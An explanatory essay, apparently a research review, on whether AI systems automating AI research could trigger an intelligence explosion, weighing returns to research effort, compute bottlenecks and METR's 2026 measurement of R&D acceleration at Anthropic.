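Both descriptions are correct, and the equation includes both. With an r of 5 and λ equal to 1, β is 0.2. As chips improve, each further *percentage* gain then takes more work, but each further *transistor* takes less. So the claim that ideas are getting harder to find is not an argument for a speed limit. The outcome of a feedback loop depends on whether the work gets harder faster than the researchers improve.

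Someone who believes in a maximum rate could still cite the 18-fold rise as evidence. If the industry was already going as fast as it could, extra researchers would achieve nothing, and we would see many more people and the same pace, as Bloom and colleagues found. Their result doesn't rule this out, because we don't know how fast chips would have improved over forty years without the extra staff.

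Two facts make a speed limit less plausible, however. Chip makers kept paying for all these researchers, which suggests they thought the researchers were worth the money. This isn't decisive, since competing companies may each have to hire more people even if the industry as a whole goes no faster. Stronger evidence comes from the first decade of Moore's law, when a much smaller industry doubled the number of components on a chip every year instead of every two. If there is a maximum rate, it must have fallen by half since then, and a maximum that falls as the technology advances is hard to distinguish from rising difficulty.

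### When the researchers run on the chips

So far the researchers have been people, whose numbers grow by a few per cent a year regardless of how fast chips get. Now suppose, as Yudkowsky did, that a fixed number of researchers run on the chips they design, so that doubling the speed of chips also doubles the speed of research. Each doubling takes more work than the last, but the researchers do that work twice as fast, so the doublings come faster and faster unless the work required at least doubles each time. In the table, the first doubling takes eighteen months, the figure Yudkowsky uses.

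| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | r | Months for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The same | infinite | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 … |
| 14% more (the rate for chips) | about 5 | 18, 10.3, 5.9, 3.4 … |
| Twice as much | 1 | 18, 18, 18, 18 … |
| Three times as much | 0.63 | 18, 27, 41, 61 … |

The top row is Yudkowsky's original series, which adds up to 36 months. Including the measured rise in difficulty lengthens the total to about 42 months, which is still finite. That rise took place over forty years and required 18 times as many researchers, but it would delay the point at which speed becomes infinite in Yudkowsky's argument by only half a year.

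The dividing line between accelerating and slowing progress is r = 1, which also follows from the equation. If R is proportional to A, the growth rate of A becomes c × A^(λ−β). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) shows this for automated researchers whose numbers rise with A. The growth rate rises with A when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than one. With the chip figures, λ − β is 0.8, and progress becomes ten times as fast after A doubles about four times. In the paper's own example, for AI software, λ − β is 0.39, and the same speedup takes 8.5 doublings.

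For Kurzweil's suggestion to hold, difficulty would have to keep up with machine researchers, so each doubling would have to take twice as much work as the last, as in the third row. In the past, each doubling took only 14% more work than the one before. Difficulty would therefore have to start rising much more steeply at about the time machines took over the research, which is the coincidence Yudkowsky refused to believe in.

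Transistors can't shrink forever, though, and chip technology might run into trouble in the same decades in which AI becomes able to do research. That wouldn't take a miracle, because both depend on how far computing has come. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current technology, and about a millionfold if engineers found ways to approach the physical limit on ordinary computation. A hundredfold improvement is between six and seven doublings, which would be enough for a great acceleration, but r might fall well below 5 along the way.

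The calculation also uses a figure for *more* researchers to predict the effect of *faster* ones. Correcting this helps Yudkowsky's case. Bloom and colleagues' numbers determine only the ratio of λ to β, which is 5. If many of the extra researchers duplicated each other's work, λ was below 1 and β must have been proportionally lower. If λ was 0.5, for example, β was 0.1. But λ doesn't apply to a team that thinks twice as fast and whose tools keep up, because that team does everything it would have done anyway in half the time. With β at 0.1, each doubling would take this team only about 7% more thinking time than the last, instead of 14%.

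Yudkowsky takes this idea to an extreme in another footnote, where he notes that many sciences seem to make about the same progress each year despite exponentially growing investment. He suspects this is because social factors dilute the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive, rather than because science gets harder, which is the usual explanation. If the same were true of chips, the extra people would have achieved almost nothing, and chips need not have become much harder to improve. In the data, this would look exactly like a speed limit, but it has the opposite implication, because a fast team of the original size would progress much faster than the old trend. Records of the total number of researchers aren't enough to tell these two possibilities apart.

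### Yudkowsky's shortcut

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to reach the table's conclusion without measuring research effort. He suggested that if difficulty rose along any regular curve that prevents an intelligence explosion, human engineers could only have improved computers more slowly than exponentially. Since they improved computers exponentially, he argued, no such curve can be right.

This holds only if research effort stayed constant. In the third row of the table, each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, and there is no explosion. A constant staff would have needed two years for one doubling, four for the next and eight for the one after that, so chips would have improved by the same fixed amount every year. That is much slower than the real record. But if the staff had also doubled every two years, the same increase in difficulty would have produced Moore's law exactly.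 The exponential record alone therefore doesn't rule out the third row.

The test also fails in the other direction. Each doubling was measured to take 14% more effort than the last, so a constant staff would have improved chips roughly in proportion to the fifth power of time, which is fast at first but slower than exponential. Yet the same rise in difficulty leads to an explosion once the researchers run on chips. Any rise in difficulty makes progress slower than exponential when effort is constant, so we can't tell from the shape of the record whether a difficulty curve allows an explosion.

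The argument works if we compare growth rates instead of the shapes of the curves. If difficulty rose regularly and fast enough to prevent an explosion, r would be one or less, and chips would have improved no faster than research effort grew. If the industry had needed twice as many researchers for every doubling, its staff would have grown by a factor of about three million between 1971 and 2014, but it grew by a factor of about 18.

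Yudkowsky had most of what he needed for this version of the argument. Earlier in the same paper, he notes that Intel had invested exponentially more hours and money in each generation of chips, but that computing power had doubled more often than the investment. A footnote credits Carl Shulman with the observation that Intel does not employ 343 million people. The comparison between computing power and investment is the right one, and it would have supported the argument better than the claim about exponential growth. His conclusion about chips still holds, but it depends on data about research effort, not just Moore's law.

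### How much help from machines the trend already contains

The estimate of 5 still leaves out Russell's point, because it measures effort in numbers of researchers and so misses how much their computers improved. If computers did part of the work, effort grew faster than 7% a year, and r must be lower than 5.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures the growth of total research effort by averaging the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. Suppose that the computing power chip designers used grew at 35% a year, as fast as chips improved, while human effort grew at 7%. If computers made up a tenth of spending, total effort grew by about 10% a year, and r was about 3.6. If they made up half, total effort grew by 21% a year, and r was about 1.7.

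On these assumptions, r stays above one unless computers did all the work, because any other weighted average of 35% and 7% is below 35%. Russell was right that we should lower our expectations because the trend already includes help from machines. With an r of 1.7, each doubling takes about 50% more work than the last, and the eighteen-month series adds up to about six years instead of three and a half. But the loop still accelerates. rwallace's constant doubling time would continue after machines took over only if they had already been doing all the work, and they clearly weren't in an industry that needed 18 times as many people.

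The result could be different because chip companies may have bought more computers each year as well as better ones, so their total computing power may have grown faster than 35% a year. If it grew at 50% a year and made up four-fifths of the effort, total effort grew by about 41% a year and r was below one. Jed's account makes a large share for computing believable in chip design, but not in the manufacturing process. Settling this would take figures on how much computing chip makers used for research and how much it contributed.

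A related correction is needed because AI researchers would add thinking but not laboratories or equipment. Forethought also estimates a historical return of about five doublings, here of computing power per dollar for each doubling of *all* the inputs to hardware research. If thinking makes up half of those inputs, doubling it alone yields about 2.5 doublings. On this estimate, the loop accelerates as long as thinking makes up more than a fifth of the inputs. This assumes that extra thinking can partly substitute for missing equipment, which isn't true when a researcher can do nothing until an experiment ends. Allowing for such corrections, Forethought gives about a 65% chance that improvements in chip technology alone could keep accelerating, if AI did all the thinking and no human obstacle such as regulation got in the way.

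That is much less confident than an r of 5 might suggest. Still, the chip data, the best long record available for the argument, favour acceleration. They contradict the idea that difficulty has risen as fast as the technology has improved.

### From chips to AI software

The figure of 5 is not a safe guide to AI software, because returns differ enormously between fields, as a comparison with the whole economy shows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015. It also equates a fiftyfold rise in total factor productivity (what an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) with more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace, or at most about 1.3% a year. Dividing 1.3 by 4.3 gives an r of about 0.3. If chips had that ratio, each doubling would take about ten times as much work as the last, and a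 closed loop would slow down almost at once.

There is no obvious reason why software should resemble chips more than it resembles the rest of the economy. Chip engineers solve a long series of physical and chemical problems to get finer patterns onto silicon, while AI researchers look for better ways to train and run a program. These two kinds of work could easily get harder at different rates.

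The inputs are also harder to measure for AI than for chips. In chips, effort grew by about 7% a year for more than forty years. At the leading AI companies, total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Staff are only one of the paper's three inputs, alongside experiment compute (the computing power used to test research ideas) and the computing power that runs AI systems as research assistants. The paper calls for the companies to publish detailed data on what they spend on experiments. Until they do, the denominator of r is partly a guess. A few years of very fast growth may also be far from a balanced growth path.

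Software progress is also hard to measure because, unlike transistor counts, it has no agreed unit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* counts two kinds of improvement together. Some let a system run or train with less computing power at the same level of ability, and others let it do things no earlier system could. The first kind fits the equation easily. If a new method halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The second kind is harder to fit because nobody knows how many ordinary AI researchers are worth one that can solve problems the others can't, and the answer changes r.

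Software may also improve less smoothly. In a comment on rwallace's essay, JoshuaZ gave the example of RSA-129, a 129-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A classic estimate put the work at about 10¹⁵ years for a fast computer, and even allowing for Moore's law it should have taken hundreds of years. People factored the number in 1994, seventeen years after its publication, because mathematicians had found much better algorithms. The essay itself gives an example of software limiting the gains from hardware. Some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s gained nothing from extra computing power, until a new search method let programs improve with every doubling. An average over a few years could easily miss such jumps or give too much weight to one of them.

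The final difference is that software doesn't have to wait for a factory. Forethought puts the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a leading AI system, and some improvements to a finished system take much less. Introducing a new chip technology into factories and producing enough chips to matter takes many months, even without building a new plant. So a software loop could start sooner and run faster than a chip loop even if its returns were lower. But those returns might be too low for the software loop to accelerate at all, since the estimate Forethought uses for them is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

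## Experiments, computing power and other things that fast thinking does not speed up

Researchers in a software loop don't have to wait for a factory, but they still have to test their ideas. They do this mostly by training AI models on large numbers of chips, and thinking a hundred times as fast doesn't shorten a training run.

### From telescopes to mathematics

Yudkowsky discussed this objection in 2013, treating time as a resource that lets events happen one after another. Neurons fire around a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps, even though billions of neurons work in parallel. A 2013 processor could perform about 10¹⁴ simple sequential steps in a day, whereas a factory would take far too long to perform even a million. Faster computers therefore allow far more sequential thinking but hardly any more sequential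 building or measuring. Sensors and robot arms had also improved more slowly than computers. If these trends continued, the fast researchers of the 36-month calculation would soon be waiting for their sensors and robot arms.

The benefit of faster thinking depends on the field. Particle physicists wait years for new accelerators, and astronomers compete for time on expensive space telescopes. Yudkowsky thought that doubling the speed of every astronomer would just make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He put theoretical mathematics at the other extreme, where the mathematicians' own thinking was almost the only limit in 2013.

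He believed that thinking was the limit in most fields, because most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the scarce input, laboratories would not leave them idle overnight. Astronomers and particle physicists, whose instruments are scarce, schedule every minute of their use. His explanation was that nobody could buy faster brains, so there was little reason to pay for instruments that could outpace the existing brains.

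The argument supports only a modest speed-up. A laboratory that works 40 hours a week leaves its instruments idle for the other 128, so researchers who never slept could use them about four times as much. The instruments would then be in constant use, and researchers could go faster only by finding ways to need fewer measurements. Some experiments also continue when nobody is in the laboratory. A biologist's cell cultures, for example, already grow overnight, and thinking faster would not make them grow faster.

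By the same test, AI research looks more like astronomy. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical essay from 2025, describes computing power as scarce at all the top AI companies. Companies don't leave such expensive chips idle overnight. Better thinking could still help, since a company can keep every chip busy with badly chosen experiments.

If instruments became the bottleneck, Yudkowsky would expect most investment to go into better instruments. But he concedes that this might not bring fast progress back, because building a telescope takes much longer than rewriting a program. He compares the delay to one in Fermi's reactor, where about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without the late ones, each neutron produced slightly less than one new neutron, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. With the same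 number of new neutrons per neutron but no delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. The delay made growth about a thousand times slower, though it was still exponential.

Yudkowsky then answers his own concession by imagining a whole civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection. It gets everything it can out of the data people have already collected and plans the quickest route to better tools. His main example is protein structure prediction. If a machine could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone, he expected molecular nanotechnology, including molecule-sized factories, to follow "very soon thereafter".

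We can now check part of this. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, which fits Yudkowsky's point about existing data. But six years later nobody has built a molecular factory. This doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold is a narrow program and can't plan the remaining steps as a superintelligence might. But it suggests that a lot of slow work can remain after the thinking part of a problem is done.

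### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, made the standard argument about partial speed-ups in 1967, when he was asking how much a computer gains from extra processors. If a fraction p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. For a project that is half thinking and half waiting, thinking ten times as fast gives a speed-up of 1.8, and infinitely fast thinking gives 2. If thinking is nine-tenths of the work, the figures are 5.3 and 10. Once thinking is fairly fast, making it faster still achieves little compared with shrinking the slow part.

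*My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, applies similar reasoning to AI companies. It estimates that AI tools make engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the researchers' work, and better algorithms also require computing power for experiments. Algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. By Amdahl's formula, these estimates imply that engineering is 35 to 45% of the whole job, so infinitely fast engineering would make AI progress 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast.

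The formula's weakness is that it assumes the slow part will stay the same size. Someone with plenty of time to think but few chips would experiment differently. They might choose experiments more carefully, try small versions first, stop failures early and learn more from each result.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is near zero, the scarcer input sets the pace. Write L for the labour that goes into research, whether people or AI systems supply it, and K for experiment compute. If the two have equal weight, the usual formula for research effort F is

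F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

For σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and economists use F = √(KL), the value it approaches. Let K and L both start at 1, so that F is 1 as well. Now multiply labour by 100 and leave compute alone. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and

F = 1/(½ + ½/100) = 1.98.

This is Amdahl's formula with half the work done 100 times as fast, so Amdahl's law is the special case σ = 0.5. With σ = 2, ρ = ½ and F = (½ + ½ × 10)² = 30.25.

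| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | No maximum |
| 2 | 30 | No maximum |

When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and more thinking can raise research effort only up to a maximum. That maximum may be high. At σ = 0.8, research could still go up to 16 times as fast without any extra chips, and people living through that would probably not think of it as a bottleneck.

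Even people who expect very fast progress think that bottlenecks would cancel much of the gain from fast thinking. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, imagines 200,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 40 times as fast as a person. Together they are equivalent to eight million workers, but they speed up AI research only about 25-fold, which is less than the 40-fold speed of a single copy. The 25-fold figure comes from a defender who summarised the scenario in a comment on the Interconnects essay, and who thought some of its numbers too aggressive. The sceptics think that bottlenecks would cancel even more of the gain.

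Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ affects a software loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above one, the loop runs away when the returns ratio r is above one, the same condition as in the simpler model without experiments. If σ is one, r has to exceed one divided by labour's weight, which is two when the weights are equal.

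If σ is below one and ideas get harder to find, the feedback loop can't cause an explosion. Research effort levels off near its maximum while each doubling still takes more work than the last, so progress speeds up for a time and then slows. With σ below one, an explosion would require ideas to get *easier* to find as the technology improves. A fixed team of people could then set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

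### What the spending of AI companies reveals

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Their method relies on prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to computing power, a company will buy much more computing power per employee if it can easily replace researchers with it, but hardly any more if it needs the two in fixed proportions. If a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power goes with 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2.

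During those years the price of a computing operation fell sharply compared with wages, and the companies' use of compute per employee rose proportionally even more. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make thinking a good substitute for experiments. At that value, with equal weights on labour and compute, 100 times the labour would produce about 35 times the research effort.

They were not sure, however, that raw computing power was the right thing to count, because researchers might need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. If so, a company with ten times the chips can run no more useful experiments than before if its models also take ten times as much computing to train. Counted this way, the cost of experiments rose faster than the cost of researchers, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically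 indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a hundred times the labour produces no extra progress.

The same 27 observations therefore support opposite answers, and both have serious problems. The worst problem is that the companies had not published how much computing power they used for research. A press report put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied that fraction to every company in every year. But the number of large experiments a company can run depends on this fraction, so they in effect assumed that the number never changed. They admit that the estimate near zero "could be badly wrong" for this reason. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation behind that estimate, which helps explain why the equation fits the data so closely.

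Nobody outside the companies knew well how compute was split between experiments and training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If that is right, experiments used nine times as much compute as training, rather than a third as much. An error of the same size every year would not affect the estimates of σ, but it is hard to trust that the split was constant when it is this uncertain.

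The rest of the data were rough too. The headcounts include people who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. They repeated the analysis in several ways, such as using only DeepMind's data or leaving out 2024, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The estimates based on large experiments stayed close to zero or below. But one estimate based on raw compute came out at 0.89 after they changed how they calculated the price of compute. That is below the dividing line, but by less than the margin of error, so the more optimistic answer isn't secure either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with seven others a year later, calls the findings inconclusive.

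Better data have begun to appear. In 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included figures on how the company allocates its computing power. One company's figures for a single point in time can't make up for the lack of good data from the previous decade, but future studies may not have to assume a constant fraction.

### Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones

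The two estimates differ largely over the size of experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted how an idea would perform at full size, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu include such a multiplier in their model but assume that it stays constant. AI researchers that were better than people at predicting full-size results from small tests would raise it, so better thinking would directly ease the bottleneck.

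Some evidence suggests that many innovations need only small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued past innovations and estimated the computing power needed to develop each one. Half would have been possible with no more than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Either is a tiny amount for a leading AI company. But the other half needed more, and the count gives minor tricks the same weight as major breakthroughs.

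A harder problem is that some ideas show their value only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example involving mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network works on each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who could do only the smaller run might reasonably drop the idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the algorithms for the main stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 8-fold and nearly 100-fold.

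Some of the past progress credited to better algorithms therefore came from running them on more chips. In a software loop the number of chips stays fixed, so the same discoveries would bring smaller gains. Davidson accepts that this counts against an explosion but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before training runs have grown much.

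In another invented example, Davidson supposes that a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, which looks like a gain of about 3.3 times, but when the company tries the new algorithms at the old size, the gain is only 2.5 times. Using the smaller gain would lower r by about a quarter, from 1.2, the figure Forethought uses for software, to 0.9. This is not a forecast, but with r so close to one, a fairly small correction can decide whether the loop accelerates.

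Some of his colleagues are more cautious about which side this fact supports. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the fact can support an argument for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model. The paper also treats it as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress.

### Better algorithms, found with more chips

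In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders had generally guessed too high, and that much of the recent gain in what AI models can do came from better algorithms and not just more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. At Anthropic, at least, the size of the final training run has not held progress back.

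We can't credit those algorithms to thinking alone. McCandlish also stressed that computing power is still an important foundation of AI research, and Anthropic's spending on it grew while its researchers were finding the algorithms. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those figures include the cost of serving customers, so experiments may have grown more slowly or more quickly than total spending. Nobody knows how many of the new algorithms Anthropic would have found with the chips it had in 2023.

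Faster research may itself be a reason to buy more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

which is the case σ = 1 with slightly unequal weights. If AI doubles the useful work of the researchers, progress goes 1.46 times as fast. The researchers now have twice as many ideas to test, however, so their company has a strong incentive to double its experiment compute as well, and then progress doubles. Tadepalli argues on these grounds that AI deserves less than half the credit for the recent acceleration that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed mostly to AI.

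This is the shift of investment that Yudkowsky described, and it is much easier with chips than with telescopes. A company with the money can rent or buy chips of an existing design within months if the supplier has stock, whereas a new particle accelerator takes many years.

AI researchers run on the same kind of hardware as their experiments, so with a fixed stock of chips, each additional AI researcher leaves less computing power for testing. The Interconnects essay expressed doubt that companies would give AI researchers free control of scarce computing power worth billions of dollars. It suggested watching whether the share of computing power going to research fell as customer demand grew. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its *research* compute used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.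 The starting share must have been tiny, but this is a large and deliberate shift towards AI labour, and it makes the essay's sceptical prediction look weaker.

### Other inputs that may run short

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experiment compute as one of five possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, the computing power that runs AI researchers, the computing power for final training runs, and data. Human labour matters as long as AI systems can do only part of the research. If these systems wrote and tested code instantly but people still had to decide which direction was promising, those decisions would become the slow part.

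Data may be harder to obtain by thought alone. The Interconnects essay argues that much progress comes from messy, exploratory work on training data, guided by hunches. The team behind Tülu 3, an openly published set of models, found that a small artificial dataset for following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. The essay calls this lucky, since nobody had been aiming for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, however, cites an argument that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely. The dispute is hard to settle because almost no figures on what the companies spend on data are public.

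AI may also speed up only some kinds of algorithm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a system that needs two processes, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. Their computing costs add up, so the overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If AI improves only the second process's efficiency, A₂, overall efficiency A can never exceed A₁, the efficiency of the first. If the two processes initially need equal resources, reducing one's needs to zero only doubles overall efficiency, as in Amdahl's law. Some components are also near their own limits. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can improve at most twofold. The paper predicts that such obstacles will produce "growth spurts", in which progress is rapid on tasks whose results are easy to check, then stalls until AI can help with the rest.

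### How a bottleneck moves

Among these findings, only those with σ below one imply a cap on research that faster or more numerous researchers can't exceed, and that cap holds only while the supply of chips stays the same. If σ is 0.5, unlimited thinking can at most double research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's experiment compute grows at that rate, unlimited thinking could produce nearly 22 times the original effort after two years.

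A rival that had the same chips but kept its original human staff would reach only about 1.8 times the original effort, because it would have far more chips than ideas to test on them. Unlimited thinking would multiply effort by two at the start and by twelve two years later. So fast thinking becomes more valuable as a company adds chips, even though the two are poor substitutes. Real companies have also hired quickly, which would narrow the gap.

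If σ is zero, the number of large experiments that companies can run limits the pace of research, but they can raise that limit by building more data centres or finding ways to learn from smaller models. If σ is 2.58, there is no such limit, and the shortage of chips only reduces what each extra researcher contributes. Individual components face physical or mathematical limits, but each applies to only one part of a system, so we can infer little from them about how good AI as a whole can become.

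How quickly the bottleneck moves depends partly on AI itself. Better systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and more experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this as a separate feedback loop, slower than the one through software because building hardware takes time. Shortages of electricity and capital could also slow this loop, as could local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

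## What was measured once AI began doing AI research

In 2008 Yudkowsky predicted that progress would speed up if researchers thought faster. Nobody could test this at the time, because there had never been any faster researchers. By 2026 people at Anthropic wrote very little code by hand. Their experiments still took time and chips, but AI did part of the thinking, so it became possible to measure whether progress had sped up.

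### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, came closest to a direct measurement. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half METR staff worked on the question at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's overall judgement was "around twice" for tasks with a clearly specified goal, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

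METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this guess substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The public can't verify much of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove any confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not have settled the matter. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani,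 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies let it use their models for free. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, which gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that AI has plausibly caused. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*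 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What the scores measure

METR used an index called AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes how it combines hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, into one score per model. It uses item response theory, the statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. In its usual form, the method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the share of questions that the model answers correctly as

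1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where k describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Each extra point of C multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. With k = 1, a model that starts at 50% on a benchmark reaches 73% after one point and 88% after two.

The index lets us compare a model with a later one even after the later one has solved all the easy benchmarks. But a point is a statistical unit, and gaining one may not take the same amount of research at the top of the scale as at the bottom. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many points a year, which isn't necessarily twice as much progress in any other sense.

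The change in the trend is still informative, because the scores had followed a fairly straight line before they began to rise faster. An odd choice of units might bend the line gradually, but it is less likely to bend it just when Anthropic's models became useful for research. Something probably changed in late 2025, though the size of the change is uncertain.

### Other causes of the bend

METR had Anthropic's internal figures and was confident that faster growth in the size of training runs had not caused the acceleration. A single unusually large model could still have caused a jump. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first of a line of models above Opus. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this model may have used more compute than the trend for Anthropic's models would predict, in which case progress might later return to a slower pace.

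The released models alone fit this explanation reasonably well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone looking only at them could see one jump at Mythos and no other change. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out because they continue along the steeper line.

The trend may have both jumped once and become steeper. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks later, it is 1.69 times the old one. These fits rest on a handful of models with wide error bars, but they suggest that part of the measured doubling may have been a one-off gain.

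A change in training methods is harder to rule out. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this possibility after METR published its assessment, on a comment thread begun two years earlier, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the public index in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through problems at length. Nobody credited AI assistants with that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models did not show a similar speedup until late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, nostalgebraist argued, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once. Perhaps Anthropic just got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year late.

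METR's finding about compute does not establish whether AI caused the speedup, because a company can move computing power from one kind of training to another without using more in total. METR did see separate figures for each kind of training, which may be why it credits AI with most of the acceleration, but readers can't check this because Anthropic removed METR's reasons. We can be fairly confident that Anthropic sped up, but much less confident that AI was the cause.

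Hiring may have helped too. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic removed that explanation.

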